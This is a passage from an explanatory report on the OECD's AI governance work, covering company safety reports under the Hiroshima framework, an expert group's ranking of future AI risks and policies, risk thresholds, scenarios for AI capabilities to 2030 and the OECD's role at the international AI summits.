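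The reports ran from nine to 60 pages. In Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions, Microsoft's report is the longest, Anthropic's has ten pages, and Fayston Preparatory School's, from Korea, has 14. Length is a poor guide to safety, and several large developers linked to documents they had published elsewhere. But comparing companies then requires following the links, and a company can change the linked page after filing.

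### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), it is simpler for small firms, covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and directs model developers, application developers and deployers to the questions relevant to them. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so it is possible to count how many organisations report a practice. This partly matches the mix of structured and open questions that Bogen and colleagues had recommended.

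Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026. Nine came from France, which held the G7 presidency and had no organisations in the first round. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and that 20 of those 26 report specific ways to identify the risks of agents.

Only eight of the 26 describe assessing the whole system as well as the model, which means looking at the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach, and the other systems it connects to. This wider assessment matters because a model that only answers questions can do much less damage than the same model with access to a company's payments. Some of the other 18 may do this without mentioning it, but eight is still a low number for organisations that chose to report on their safety practices.

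More than 50 organisations had pledged by the launch to complete the new questionnaire, but fewer than half of them appeared on the OECD's list of reports at the end of November. The OECD had set a deadline of 1 September for reports to count towards its next analysis. It has since moved the deadline to 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

### Which leading developers have reported

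| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes | No, despite a pledge |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

Google's 2026 entry is uncertain because the OECD's list leaves one American organisation's name blank in each round. In 2025 that organisation was Google.

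At least nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations must report at least every 12 months or risk losing their listing. Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025, so it was overdue by the end of November 2026.

### Are unverified reports worth having?

Supporters of the framework argue that it makes companies answer the same questions in public, helps them learn from one another and saves them from describing their practices differently for every government. The software company Salesforce makes the last of these arguments in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, and adds that openness can help a company compete. Salesforce has reported in both rounds and has an interest in looking responsible. But reporting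 plausibly does help companies internally, because they have to find out who is responsible for each risk and may find risks that nobody is responsible for.

The main objection is that nobody checks the substance of the answers. The OECD's staff confirm only that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. A listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD can remove an organisation that acts contrary to its own report, but someone else would probably have to discover the discrepancy first.

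The reports are therefore most useful as public commitments. If a company writes that it tests every agent before release and a journalist or former employee shows otherwise, the company will find it harder to claim it was misunderstood. It is much harder to hold a company to a vague answer, so the missing test results matter more than the number of reports.

The EU's AI Act has much stronger formal requirements. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to regulators, and the European Commission can fine them. But much of that information never becomes public, whereas anyone can read a Hiroshima report.

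The questionnaire overlaps with EU requirements enough to save some work. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that 80% of the new questions touch on those requirements. Only 58% of that group align strongly or partially, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire.

A legal duty does not guarantee that companies will comply, either. The Act requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that many summaries were missing and others were very hard to find.

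Outside auditors could address the lack of verification more directly. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire them by the end of the year. This commitment is also voluntary, and the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. But the commitment includes Meta and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, neither of which has filed a Hiroshima report. An auditor with access to a company's records can also check whether it does what it claims, although outsiders will benefit only if they can see the findings.

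## Assessing future AI risks and advising governments at the summits

Incident reports and company questionnaires cover AI that already exists. To look further ahead, Perset's staff work with the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, which helps governments prepare for several possible futures.

### The workshop of October 2022

On 20 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Perset's AI Unit and the foresight unit held a closed workshop on future risks from AI. The OECD's summary lists 20 participants, nine of them OECD staff. Four of the 11 outsiders worked at leading AI companies: Jack Clark at Anthropic, Jade Leung at OpenAI, and Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah at DeepMind. Most of the others came from policy and research groups, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute.

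Participants agreed that future AI could produce "critical risks, including potential existential risks", and that these merit governments' attention. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Participants thought that both narrow systems, built for a single task, and more general ones could pose such risks.

This was the experts' view, not OECD policy. The OECD described the workshop as an initial discussion with people who focus on long-term risks, so it is unsurprising that they agreed those risks matter. The OECD planned to seek broader input later. Three companies building the technology also attended, which is more notable, although the summary doesn't attribute any opinion to a named person.

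Some of what they expected has happened. They thought language models would reach an important milestone when they could use the internet and act as agents, and that such systems might replace well-paid workers, such as programmers, before low-paid ones. They admitted that AI forecasting mostly assumed steady progress, even though breakthroughs had repeatedly surprised the field. They also acknowledged "very little understanding" of how significant the risks were.

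### The Expert Group on AI Futures

The broader input came from an expert group that first met on 13 July 2023. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) describes the group's purpose as advising governments on AI's possible milestones, benefits and risks, and on policies to shape them. Its three co-chairs are Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who directs the Centre for Human-Compatible AI; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, the German official who spoke at the launch of OECD.AI.

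The group began with 54 experts from at least 21 countries, and a year later it had more than 65. Its membership was more varied than the workshop's. It included Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on existential risk, as well as Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Daniel Leufer of Access Now, whose organisations concentrate on harms that AI causes today. According to the OECD's summary, members agreed at the first meeting to respect their differences and not to force a consensus. Experts can do this more easily than the OECD's governments, which usually have to agree on a text before publishing it.

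### How the group chose its priorities

OECD staff gathered possible benefits, risks and policy solutions from research and earlier events. Members then checked the list and suggested additions. According to the OECD (2024) summary of the second meeting, this produced a survey of 131 items: 21 benefits, 43 risks and 67 solutions.

From August 2023, members gave each item scores from 0 to 10 for importance and "actionability". Importance meant how much governments should focus on the item, given the size and probability of its effects. Actionability meant how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will. Staff also calculated how much members disagreed about each item.

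Plotting one score against the other sorted the items into four groups. Staff called an important item that governments could readily act on a "policy opportunity", and an important but difficult one "heightened attention needed". They first labelled items that scored low on both "not worth it", then softened this to "not high priority".

Staff sketched desirable and undesirable futures using items that ranked in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. This would have excluded any grave risk that seemed hard to reduce. Members saw a related problem and asked the OECD to make clear that a low actionability score meant an item was difficult, not unimportant.

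By June 2024 the list had shrunk slightly, to 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to the OECD (2024) summary of the fifth meeting. A draft report picked out ten of each and compared them with what governments were already doing. The final version, the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, came out in November 2024. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* sets out the three lists, shortened here:

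| Benefits | Risks | Policy actions |
|---|---|---|
| Faster scientific breakthroughs | More sophisticated cyberattacks | Set clear rules, especially on liability |
| Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Restrict or ban harmful uses |
| Less poverty and inequality | Races that put speed before safety | Require developers to disclose key information |
| Progress on climate change and other global problems | AI objectives that don't match human intentions | Manage risks throughout a system's life |
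| Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Reduce competitive races |
| Better production and distribution of information | Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Invest in AI safety research |
| Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance | Prepare workers for disruption |
| Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up | Empower civil society |
| Stronger citizens and civil society | Opaque systems and weak accountability | Prevent excessive concentration of power |
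| More transparent and accountable institutions | Greater inequality | Aim policies at specific benefits |

The OECD does not say that the lists are ranked, so cyberattacks were not necessarily the experts' greatest concern. Inequality appears among both the benefits and the risks because AI's effect on it depends on who shares in the gains. The size of those gains is also very uncertain. The OECD cites estimates ranging from a 1% rise in global GDP by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over several decades.

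### Where the experts disagreed

The clearest disagreement was over whether humans could lose control of AI. Some members rated this among the most important risks and others among the least important, according to the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024). If half the group scores a risk at 10 and the other half at 0, the average is 5, and a government that saw only that average could conclude that all the experts were moderately worried.

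Members agreed much more about a closely related problem, the lack of reliable methods for aligning AI with human values, which they ranked among the most important risks. Someone who doubts that AI will ever escape human control can still worry about a recruitment system that learns to discriminate from past hiring decisions.

There was also considerable agreement on solutions. The most widely supported included liability rules, research on testing AI systems, a requirement that AI identify itself to the people it talks to, and controls on training and releasing high-risk models. Moratoriums on advanced AI had less support, as did international declarations on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks.

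AGI came up again throughout the June 2024 meeting. Some members wanted to study what governments should do if it arrived by 2027 or sooner. Others thought the subject already got too much attention, and one said big technology companies often drove the discussion to help them raise money. Another suggested studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically while familiar faults, such as invented facts, remain.

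Agreement in such a mixed group is useful evidence that a policy can appeal to people with very different worries, but much weaker evidence of how likely a risk is. The importance score combined probability with severity, so a common but modest harm and an unlikely catastrophe could both score 8, even though they call for different policies. The foresight unit tried to address this in 2024 with a separate exercise, in which it collected probability estimates and compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events in general.

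The choice of experts also affects the results. Some members suspected that the group favoured familiar ideas, including AI safety, and that this might explain why risks scored somewhat higher than benefits. Others pointed out that the survey included few questions about how fast AI would develop, although governments can cope with gradual change much more easily than sudden change of the same size.

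### When should a model trigger extra precautions?

In 2024 the group began considering risk thresholds, which are levels of risk, ability or computing power beyond which a developer must take extra precautions. Many existing thresholds are based on the computing power used to train a model because it is easy to measure, but critics call these levels arbitrary.

The OECD surveyed 166 members of its expert network and received 45 responses to a public consultation. According to the OECD (2025) summary of the November 2024 meeting, respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that different purposes need different thresholds, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They were less sure how to make thresholds work. They lacked reliable ways to estimate risks and assess what models can do, and they disagreed about what should happen when a model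 exceeds a threshold.

At the meeting, participants compared thresholds to speed limits. Speed limits make sense because driving becomes much more dangerous above a certain speed, but nobody has shown that AI risk rises in the same way with computing power. Some experts also noted that while a model's danger can be measured, deciding how much danger is acceptable is a value judgement that better tests cannot settle.

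### Scenarios to 2030 and AI agents

The same meeting concluded that the group's particular strength was scenarios. Perset and Luis Aranda then worked on a set of them with the foresight unit. Hamish Hobbs, who had attended the 2022 workshop from Longview Philanthropy and later joined the OECD, drafted the paper. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four possibilities:

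| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Detailed instructions, context and checking |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Clear tasks and review of important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take people a month | Broad goals and limits |
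| Progress accelerates | Cognitive work at or above human level, including revising its own strategic goals | Collaboration where necessary |

The scenarios draw on expert interviews, a review of research and projections of past trends. Each is rated on nine OECD scales, which cover abilities such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. Variants allow for uneven progress, including one in which AI is very capable on a computer but not in the physical world.

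The paper treats all four scenarios as plausible and gives no probabilities, so it is more useful for testing a plan than for choosing one. For example, a four-year retraining scheme for office workers might work well if AI progress slows, but if progress continues, it might prepare people for jobs that AI already does by the time they finish. A finance ministry still has to decide how much to spend preparing for each scenario.

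The analysis uses information up to October 2025, and the lower end of its range already looks dated. Leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is part of the paper's scenario for 2030 if progress slows. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the paper describes. The paper carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or of GPAI's members.

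Work on AI agents developed alongside the scenarios. In November 2024 Yuko Harayama, head of GPAI's Tokyo centre, proposed studying agents' benefits and risks and how to classify them. Members warned that agents would need to be defined carefully, because a language model connected to other software can affect the world even if it doesn't count as an agent. One member suggested adding agents to the OECD's existing framework for classifying AI systems. By March 2025 the group had begun more detailed work on agents and AI capabilities, according to the OECD (2025) summary of that month's meeting.

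### Perset's caution about regulation

In the Rathenau Instituut's 2021 interview *Policy experiments are important to provide controlled and transparent AI systems*, Perset said that "we should move slowly when it comes to regulating an emerging technology". The reason was partly safety, because very strict rules can hold back inventions that would make AI more trustworthy, such as tools for detecting bias.

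Perset favoured policy experiments, in which governments test a policy in a controlled setting, evaluate it, then expand, change or abandon it. Duties should become stricter as risk rises. A voluntary code may be enough for a low-risk system, while a high-risk one needs disclosure and a way to enforce compliance. Perset contrasted AI that predicts when factory machines will need maintenance with a video recommendation engine for children, which raises very different concerns.

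In a TechCrunch interview in March 2024, Perset named three pressing issues: closing the gap between policymakers and technologists, making rules compatible across borders, and tracking incidents. All three are also tasks of the OECD's AI division, so she was describing its programme as much as her own view. In 2025 she warned that widely shared algorithms create shared risks. The OECD had similarly warned in 2024 that organisations in many countries were exposed to the same biases and security flaws because they relied on the same models and datasets.

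Participants in the 2022 workshop argued that governments should address AI risks before they escalate, because many grow as systems become more capable and more widely used. They also feared that if a few companies held most of the power, governments would make rushed policy after the models were already in use. In 2023, however, some members of the expert group saw a tendency to regulate too early, on the basis of hypothetical harms.

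Whether a policy experiment is suitable depends largely on whether a mistake can be undone. Experiments suit a video recommender, since officials can watch for harm and change the rules. They are poorly suited to sudden or irreversible harms, because the damage happens before the evidence arrives. Shared algorithms make this worse, because a careful trial in one country does little to contain a flaw in a model that dozens of countries use.

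Perset's principle of stricter duties for higher risks partly answers this objection, but it requires someone to measure the risk in advance. In 2021 Perset quoted the British peer Tim Clement-Jones on the need to "calibrate the risk". Three years later, the OECD's survey on thresholds found that reliable methods were still missing. That favours introducing testing and disclosure requirements early for the most advanced models. These would produce the missing evidence, and governments could relax them if the danger turned out to be small. Caution makes more sense for detailed rules about how developers should build their systems. Perset's advice to move slowly predates ChatGPT, so it would be unfair to treat it as a judgement on the AI of 2026.

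### What the OECD brought to the summits

The OECD attended the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but the signatories of the resulting declaration were 28 governments and the EU. The declaration led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The OECD can comment on the report through its representative on the advisory panel, which also includes representatives of 30 countries, the UN and the EU.

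The Seoul summit of May 2024 drew attention to risk thresholds, and the OECD responded afterwards with a public consultation on them.

Before the Paris summit of February 2025, Bengio presented a draft of the safety report to the Expert Group on AI Futures. Members welcomed it and discussed the need to separate reports on the science from reports on policy. The OECD's own main product was the Hiroshima reporting framework, which it launched just before the summit.

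The OECD was more visible in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the OECD (2026) programme, it helped organise sessions on AI transparency and on open-source tools for safe AI, and one with the Dutch government on food systems. Ministers also met there as the GPAI Council, but their decisions were not the summit's.

The scenarios paper appeared the same month. It contributed to the 2026 edition of the safety report, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Hobbs and colleagues, in turn, thank Bengio and several of the report's writers for their help. Because each publication influenced the other, governments should not count them as independent assessments if they describe a similar range of futures.
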